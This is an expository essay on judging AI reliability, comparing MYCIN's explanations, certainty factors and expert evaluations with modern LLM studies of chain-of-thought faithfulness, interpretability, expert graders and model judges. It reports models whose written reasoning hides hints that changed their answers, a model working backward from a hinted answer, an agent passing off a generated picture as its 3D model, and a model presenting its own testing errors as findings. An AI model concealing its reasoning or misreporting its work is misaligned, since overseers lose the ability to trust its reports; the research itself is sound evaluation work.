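William Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. He described the problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983). One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN had no record of this reason, so a student who asked why could only get the rule again.

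The missing reason matters for reliability as well as for teaching. Only a doctor who knows the reason can tell when to break the rule, for example if a child has a life-threatening infection and no other available drug would work.

Clancey found other things that the explanations left out. MYCIN tried rules in the order people had entered them, so the true answer to "why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" might be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. The weights were also less clear than they looked, because a weight could reflect both how strongly a symptom pointed to a disease and how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment.

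Clancey wrote a program that gave medical reasons for 40 of the meningitis rules. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and weakens the patient's defences. MYCIN did not use any of this to reach its diagnosis, so the better explanation justified the rule but did not report what MYCIN had done.

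When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not do so either. So even for MYCIN, a faithful explanation could show which rule produced the answer, but reasons to trust the rule had to come from elsewhere.

### Heat maps that ignored the network

The result of a logistic regression is still easy to trace because it comes from one short sum, but a deep neural network has no such sum. Feature-attribution methods try to make up for this by scoring each part of the input for its effect on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the output *S* would change if the input *x* changed slightly. For an image, *x* is the value of one pixel, and the scores for all the pixels form a heat map called a saliency map. Other methods adjust the gradient to get a cleaner map. Integrated gradients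 adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the layers.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that how sensible a map looks is a poor test of the method that produced it, though developers often relied on it. The researchers replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change too. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. The plain gradient and another method, GradCAM, passed the test.

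A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network. People had found the maps convincing partly because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird".

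The tests can rule a method out, but a method that passes may still be wrong about which pixels mattered. They also set a useful precedent by evaluating explanations against a known change in the network instead of by whether people liked them.

### Written reasoning in language models

The working that many LLMs write out before they answer is called a chain of thought. It reads like a MYCIN explanation, but MYCIN computed its answers by applying its rules, whereas an LLM computes in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as they work out the next token. The written steps can affect the answer because they feed back into the input, but the network may also reach the answer some other way and write steps that only appear to lead to it.

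Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning a correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measures how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. As Young (2026) describes the design in *Lie to Me*, a model answers multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length and detail are poor signs of honesty. In another experiment, training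 rewards led the models to rely on hints more and more, but they mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The score is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

which came to 7,161 / 10,276, or about 70 percent. The models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and their size explained almost none of the difference. The table gives the results for each hint under two ways of judging the reasoning. It omits the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place and so had no wording to acknowledge.

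| Hint in the prompt | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords, then three other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

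The two columns differ most for the professor. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's view as an acknowledgement, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on it. A model might mention the professor's view, say it will work the problem out independently, and then reach the professor's wrong answer. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on the definition, which here changes the result by over 40 points.

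The faithfulness rate therefore depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for judging differed, and the model may have changed in between. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, and in those cases it was accurate to leave the hint out of the reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still dangerous.

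A doctor may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer. In Young's study, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the answers mentioned hints, according to a rough keyword count. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

### When the written steps do the work

Hint tests focus on cases where a model has a shortcut. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, studied a task where the steps are useful. The prompt lists facts about invented words, in the form "the *r* of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each result.

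To test whether a model used a written step, researchers ran the model again with one fact changed so that the step had a different result. They then copied the activations for that step into the original run. If the model was using the step, its final answer should switch to a word they could predict in advance. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this happened 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when they put the same activations in a random place. Changing the fact in the prompt itself produced the predicted switch only 83 percent of the time, so 76.9 percent is close to the maximum.

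A more common test, which needs fewer resources, edits the text of the step and lets the model continue. It gave 88.2 percent on the same problems. The gap was widest, about 20 points, on the easiest chains. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that carried the answer fell from 68 percent on two-step chains to 30 percent on six-step ones. The smaller model still wrote out all its steps, but most of them had little to do with its answer on the hard problems.

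These results are compatible with the hint studies. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. On this view, a doctor can trust the written reasoning for a complicated dose calculation more than a written defense of a drug that the prompt had already suggested. But models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

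Many researchers have nevertheless treated a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involve chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning being faithful. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 made such a claim.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research studies a network's activations and weights directly. Its basic unit is often the neuron, which computes one number, its activation, from its inputs. In an LLM, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the data passing through the network. This makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

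Early researchers found neurons that were hard to interpret, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, so researchers trained a second model to separate these concepts into "features" with one meaning each. Anthropic (2025) describes its approach as finding features, then tracing the "circuits" through which they interact to produce an answer.

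Circuits can show directly that an explanation is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues recount two examples. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly using features that resemble a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. In the second, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The written solution looked like an ordinary calculation, but the circuit showed that the model had worked backward from 4 to an intermediate value that would lead to it.

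Work in 2026 suggests that the second model may often be unnecessary. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could trace circuits through ordinary neurons, which represented the computation as sparsely as learned features did. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. In the image network that had convinced many of them, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to 99 to 100 percent with the same size and training data. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

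Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. One neuron in a Llama model seems to respond to two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Bible, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

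A model can be hard to read as a whole even if each of its parts is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed grows about twentyfold. Someone inspecting a larger model therefore has more neurons to read.

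### From a cause to a failure rate

A reliability figure for the antibiotic adviser would be its failure rate for a given group of patients. To get one from interpretability, researchers would need to know which internal patterns lead to bad advice and how often each occurs among those patients, and to show that they had missed no important pattern. None of the work above comes close to this. A traced circuit explains one answer to one prompt, and researchers may need a new trace for the next patient. MYCIN's rule 145, by contrast, removes clindamycin for every patient with meningitis, so a specialist has to read it only once.

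Neurons have general descriptions, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by Shone and Dunlap, tested how useful these are. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Researchers measure such a detector's error rate by ordinary testing, running it on texts whose correct labels they know.

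The same study also gives the best case for examining a model's internals. Some developers train models to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then check that the models can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, although test scores alone would have suggested it was gone. Examining the neurons helped to show how the methods hide it.

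Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, but that over the past year it has given priority to monitoring models for problems that aren't stated in their output and to finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding these causes is similar to what TEIRESIAS did for MYCIN. In both cases, investigators start from a known problem and look for the part of the system responsible.

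## Comparison with human experts

Specialists in infectious disease were the people best able to recognise MYCIN's errors, so its builders measured the program by how often such specialists approved of its advice. They ran three evaluations in the 1970s and improved the study design each time. People who evaluate LLMs now use much the same design, and they too have difficulty because experts often disagree with one another.

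### MYCIN's three evaluations

By 1973, the MYCIN team had run about a hundred cases of blood infection through the program, correcting its rules as problems came up. Its advice increasingly impressed two team members, Cohen and Axline. But according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account by MYCIN's builders, the team thought anecdotal praise was not enough evidence and planned a formal test.

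For the first study, Shortliffe asked five infectious-disease faculty and fellows at Stanford to review MYCIN's advice on 15 patients. Each ran one case on the program and read printouts of the other 14. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75 percent, but the team didn't know how to interpret it. Nobody had measured how much approval a human specialist would get. The evaluators knew they were judging a computer program and seemed to apply stricter standards than they would have to a colleague. They also complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patient from a printout. Since all five worked where MYCIN was built, their approval might have reflected local prescribing habits.

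In the second study, in the mid-1970s, ten evaluators, five of them from outside Stanford, received copies of the patients' charts and a small fee. Some still took more than a year to return their forms. The team had improved the rules considerably by then, but approval was again about 75 percent. The evaluators still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was. The team had wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90 percent of cases before any clinical use, but it now began to wonder whether anyone could get more than 75 percent approval.

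The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), addressed this by giving people the same test as MYCIN. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's rules chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The hospital's actual treatments made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists who had published on meningitis then rated all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and a standard format. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

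Evaluators could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, the first two ratings count as acceptance.

| Prescriber | Accepted ratings, out of 80 | Cases accepted by a majority, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
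| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, ten points below MYCIN. A majority of evaluators accepted MYCIN's treatment in 70 percent of cases, close to the disappointing figure from the earlier studies, but the faculty averaged only 44 percent by that measure. The 90 percent target had therefore been unrealistic, and the team could only discover this by including human prescribers.

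Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are very few. The physician had also picked them for difficulty and variety, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, seven majority acceptances would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent. The study is good evidence that MYCIN was in the same range as the specialists on hard meningitis cases, but it can't establish that MYCIN was better.

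### How often the experts agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 ratings to see how often the evaluators agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports his finding that two randomly chosen evaluators would agree only 59.1 percent of the time on whether a randomly chosen prescription was acceptable.

Some of that agreement is luck. In 428 of the 800 ratings, or 53.5 percent, the evaluator accepted the prescription. Two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree with probability

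0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

so the specialists did only about nine points better than coin-tossers. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither side had a two-thirds majority.

Letsinger also found 37 ratings, or 4.6 percent, that contradicted other ratings by the same evaluator. In 15 of these, an evaluator did not accept a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended. In the other 22, an evaluator gave different ratings to identical treatments for the same patient. Some evaluators may have considered the doses shown on the forms, which they were supposed to ignore here. The contradictory ratings averaged nearly four per prescriber, while MYCIN's lead over the best faculty specialist was two ratings.

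He looked for a cause that the team could remove, such as a few confusing cases or a few eccentric prescribers, but the disagreement was spread across many cases and many prescribers. Differences in strictness didn't explain it either, since evaluators with similar acceptance rates agreed with each other barely more than other pairs did. There were slight signs of rival schools of thought, but they explained little of the disagreement.

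In one such disagreement, over a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice as not acceptable. MYCIN therefore did not get majority approval, even though penicillin would have worked.

Such disagreement among evaluators limits what any evaluation can detect. If the evaluators had split evenly on every prescription, all ten prescribers would have scored about 40 out of 80, whatever their skill. The difference between the student and the specialists was large enough to detect anyway. Disagreement also limits how high scores can go. When Letsinger treated the evaluators as prescribers and scored them using their colleagues' ratings, they averaged 69.9 percent. Even this may be too high, because they could look at the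 ten prescriptions before settling on their own.

### Why the standard was not the patient's recovery

MYCIN's builders considered judging its advice by what happened to the patients, but rejected this because patients with severe infections sometimes die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong drug. The organism that the laboratory eventually finds is also an unfair standard in some cases. For example, MYCIN might recommend drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the culture might grow a fifth, so rare that no specialist expected it. The advice would still have been sensible given what anyone knew at the time. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

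A study can reasonably use experts' judgments as the standard for scoring a system, but the system will then lose marks for correctly identifying something the experts missed. Such a study can therefore show that a system matches experts, but not that it surpasses them in judgment.

Yu and colleagues also checked the treatments against the laboratory result (last column of the table). Both MYCIN's treatment and the hospital's would have worked against the organism in all ten cases, but the hospital achieved this partly by prescribing generously. Its physicians gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Counting only missed organisms would therefore reward a program for prescribing every drug to every patient. Approval counts don't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, since an untreated case of tuberculous meningitis and a debatable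 choice of penicillin each count as one "not acceptable".

### Cases with a confirmed diagnosis

Diagnosis is easier to score than treatment because surgery or an autopsy sometimes reveals the answer. In 1982, Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-I, a University of Pittsburgh program that covered most of internal medicine, on 19 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. The cases included 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-I found 25 of them, the hospital's clinicians had found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal had found 35. Miller and his colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

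When the diagnosis has been confirmed, there is no dispute over who is right, but the test can include only patients whose diagnosis was eventually confirmed. Journals also choose cases because they are instructive, so the program's score of 25 out of 43 does not show how well it would do with ordinary patients.

Berner and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 1994, with four commercial programs: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, which descended from INTERNIST-I. Ten experts wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients. The weakest program listed the correct diagnosis in 52 percent of cases, and the strongest in 71 percent. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the programs' suggestions were relevant.

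The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had listed as reasonable, but each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant once they saw them. If Berner's group had scored the programs only against the experts' original lists, it would have counted those suggestions as mistakes. Experts who read a system's answer before judging it can give credit for good ideas missing from a list written in advance, but they may also be persuaded by bad ones, particularly if the system writes as fluently as an LLM.

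### Experts as graders of language models

The closest modern counterpart of the meningitis study is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by a person and some by a model. The experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 study, to be better than or as good as the human professional's 47.6 percent of the time.

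The graders didn't know whose work they were reading, but they could sometimes guess. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. MYCIN's team had avoided this by putting every prescription into one format, which was possible because a prescription is a short list of drugs. Reports and slide decks are harder to standardize because their style is part of what the client pays for.

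GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. This looks much better than the 59 percent for MYCIN's evaluators, but the two measures differ. Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

so a grader who calls a tie gets half marks for agreeing with one who doesn't. Agreement was also higher for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. As models approach human quality, one should therefore expect their graders to disagree more.

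Medicine has much more data on such disagreements now than in 1979. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of conversations about health, with criteria for a good reply, such as whether it asks for missing information. To check the grading, physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases, most of which had only two graders. They marked a criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of cases. Asking yes-or-no questions about a single criterion seems to have helped, but not enough to produce a consensus.

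The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the grades, and dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Letsinger had likewise found that strictness explained almost nothing. A hospital that wants more consistent grades would therefore gain little by replacing its harshest graders. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on the borderline ones.

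The study found one cause of disagreement that evaluators can address. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, but they didn't change when the medical question itself had no settled answer. MYCIN's first evaluators had also complained about missing information. Fuller case descriptions should help somewhat, although missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

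### The Remote Labor Index

Experts who grade one document at a time may not learn whether a system can finish a whole job. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its output with the original human work. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the output as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

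In October 2025, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. In GDPval, published the same month, models matched professionals on nearly half the tasks. Both figures compare AI with experienced people and are probably right, but the tasks differ. GDPval's tasks came with full instructions and usually ended in an office document, while the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models and videos, for which agents of that time often delivered corrupted or unfinished files. A claim that AI is as good as an expert is therefore informative only with a list of the tasks, just as an engineer's reliability figure needs stated conditions.

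The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise up to July occurred because the evaluators had started giving agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission.

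Models of the same generation do worse when their work is held to the standard expected of an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked it against the items they would expect an employee to satisfy. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65 percent of the items on average, but their work on every task would have gone back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about those models. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models, and none met the employee standard. The Remote Labor Index measures only whether the work is as good as one freelancer's, which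 may itself have flaws, so a model can do well on it and still fall short of Epoch's standard.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, far more often than MYCIN's or GDPval's did. But almost all the work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree on about 95 percent of them, because both would reject nearly all of them, so the high figure is weak evidence that the evaluators could recognise a success. The researchers also rechecked every project marked as successful, which is a better safeguard, and they expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex. At an acceptance rate of 41.3 percent, random verdicts would agree only about half the time, so agreement between evaluators would now be much more informative.

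The evaluators also know which work is the freelancer's, just as MYCIN's first two panels knew they were judging a computer. If the evaluators are harder on AI, as those panels seemed to be, the published rates are too low.

### Why models began to grade models

The MYCIN team limited its study to ten patients because each of the eight outside specialists had to rate 100 prescriptions. Evaluating LLMs takes far more labour, because new models appear every few weeks and each produces long answers on any subject. In GDPval, seven models each attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 13,860 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so one person would need about seven years of full-time work to complete them all.

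Evaluators can economise by spending less time on each judgment. On the Remote Labor Index, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, though the projects had often taken days to produce. That may be plenty of time to spot an empty file or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, but it may not be enough to find one wrong dimension in an otherwise competent architectural model.

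The other way to save money is to have an LLM do the grading. A program gives the LLM a prompt containing the task, the answer and the grading instructions, then records its verdict. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 this way to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. GDPval's grader, based on GPT-5, compares two pieces of work as the human experts do. Such a grader costs little and is always available, so developers can run it on every new version of a model.

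The case for trusting language models as graders rests on how often they agree with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55 to 75 percent of the time, the same range as agreement between physicians. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

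Comparisons with human experts can make a model grader look more reliable than it is. The errors of many independent experts partly cancel out, because some are too strict about a given answer and others too lenient. A model grader may err in the same direction every time, in which case repeating the grading makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error. Its overall agreement with the experts can still be high if most of the cases are easy.

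### Biases in model graders, and repairs

One such bias is towards answers from related models. GDPval's grader agreed less with the human experts when it assessed OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to rate their own answers more highly. The simplest fix is to use a grader from another developer, or a panel of several graders. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical study in which a jury of LLMs reached a reliability score of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians, though neither score is high on a scale where 1 is perfect.

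Lianmin Zheng's group found other biases in the models of 2023. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time, so they asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. When they padded answers with reworded copies of points already made, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 9 percent. GPT-4 also tended to accept wrong solutions to mathematics problems, even some problems it could solve itself. It misjudged 14 of 20 at first, and 3 of 20 after the researchers had it solve each problem separately and gave it that solution for reference.

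These repairs work when the prompt contains everything the grader needs. On the Remote Labor Index, the grader must open and inspect files of completed work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for this, an agent with access to the relevant applications. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its acceptance rate on four earlier models roughly matched that of the human evaluators, then tested it on two models that had not been used for this adjustment.

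| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted all of GPT-5.5's real successes, it must also have wrongly accepted 17.9 − 6.25 = 11.65 percent of all projects, or about 12 percent of the work that people rejected. For the earlier models, the corresponding share was at most about 3 percent. The judge had not changed, but it had become at least four times as likely to accept bad work because the newer models' failures were harder to spot.

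An AI grader tends to be weak at the same things as the system it grades, which was much less of a worry when specialists graded MYCIN. For example, a client wanted a bathroom design shown as a realistic picture of a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, malformed model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and current agents operate such software poorly.

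The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so developers can use it to see whether a new version has improved. The Center for AI Safety still relies on people to measure the automation rate itself. A cheaper compromise would be to have people grade a random sample of each new model's work and correct the automated rate accordingly. The sample has to come from the new model, because a correction based on the earlier four models would have missed most of the error. Mazeika and colleagues suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time as the work gets harder to judge, but MYCIN's team had trouble recruiting even the eight such evaluators it needed.

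## Stated confidence and how often it is right

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules were often unsure of the conclusions in them. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by MYCIN's builders, the two physicians on the project kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". A rule that concluded "the organism is *E. coli*" would have overstated what they meant, so the team gave nearly every rule a number for the strength of its evidence.

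If a system states its confidence as a number, people can compare that number with how often the system is right. Nobody could do this for MYCIN, because the meaning of its numbers was not clear enough.

### Certainty factors

A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a conclusion. At 1 the evidence proves the conclusion, at −1 it disproves it, and at 0 it has no bearing. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combines them as

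*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, the second rule closes a fraction *y* of the gap between *x* and 1. If one rule supports *E. coli* at .6 and another at .5, the result is .6 + .5 × .4 = .8. The order of the rules doesn't matter. The total never exceeds 1, but it can get close quickly, and ten rules at .3 each give .97.

The first version of MYCIN kept one total for supporting evidence and another for opposing evidence, and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between .4 and .8 would bring the first total to about .999. A single opposing rule at .8 then left .999 − .8 = .199. Since MYCIN disregarded anything at .2 or below, one rule could cancel nine, and this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula for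 two factors of opposite sign to

(*x* + *y*) / (1 − the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|)

The same evidence now gives .199 / .2, which is more than .99.

### How much the exact weights mattered

In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how far MYCIN's advice depended on its certainty factors, which the program stored on a scale from 0 to 1000. They rounded the factors in all the rules to coarser and coarser scales and reran the ten meningitis cases from the comparison with specialists.

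| Values a positive weight could take | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (0, 100, 200 and so on) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 (0, 500, 1000) | 9 | 3 |

The rounding in the last row changed the weights drastically. Apart from rules that were certain, the most common weights in MYCIN were .8 and .2, which were rounded to 1 and 0. Seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. MYCIN's builders explained that its chains of rules were short and most conclusions came from a single rule, so the program seldom had to combine weights. One drug also often works against many organisms, so the treatment could stay the same when the list of suspected organisms changed.

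This helped anyone who wanted to use the program, since specialists did not need to agree on exact numbers. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, had warned in a 1976 email that infectious-disease experts on the East Coast would probably reject Stanford's numbers. But the test also implies that MYCIN's good advice is poor evidence that its weights were accurate. The weights seem to have worked mostly as labels for "strong" and "weak" when the program chose a treatment. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, likewise observed that several expert systems had succeeded despite being insensitive to such numbers.

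As Clancey noted, a weight could also reflect how important it was to consider a disease. The rule about *Pseudomonas* in burned patients had extra weight because the infection is often fatal. A weight of .2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20 percent, or that the rule's author was only 20 percent sure of any connection. Because a weight could mean any of these things, counting patients could not show that it was wrong.

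### Objections from probability theory

The formal definition of a positive factor does use probabilities. As van der Gaag sets out in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, it is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

(probability after the evidence − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first gets a factor of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 and the second 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher.

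Adams also found that much of MYCIN's method was ordinary probability theory with a hidden assumption that pieces of evidence are independent. This assumption restricts which weights can be used together. If one patient in 11 has a disease and one finding supports it at .7, an independent second finding cannot support it at more than about .04, or the probability of disease given both findings would exceed 1. Specialists who chose weights one rule at a time could not notice such conflicts. Adams thought MYCIN succeeded anyway because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and expected the method to do worse in many other fields.

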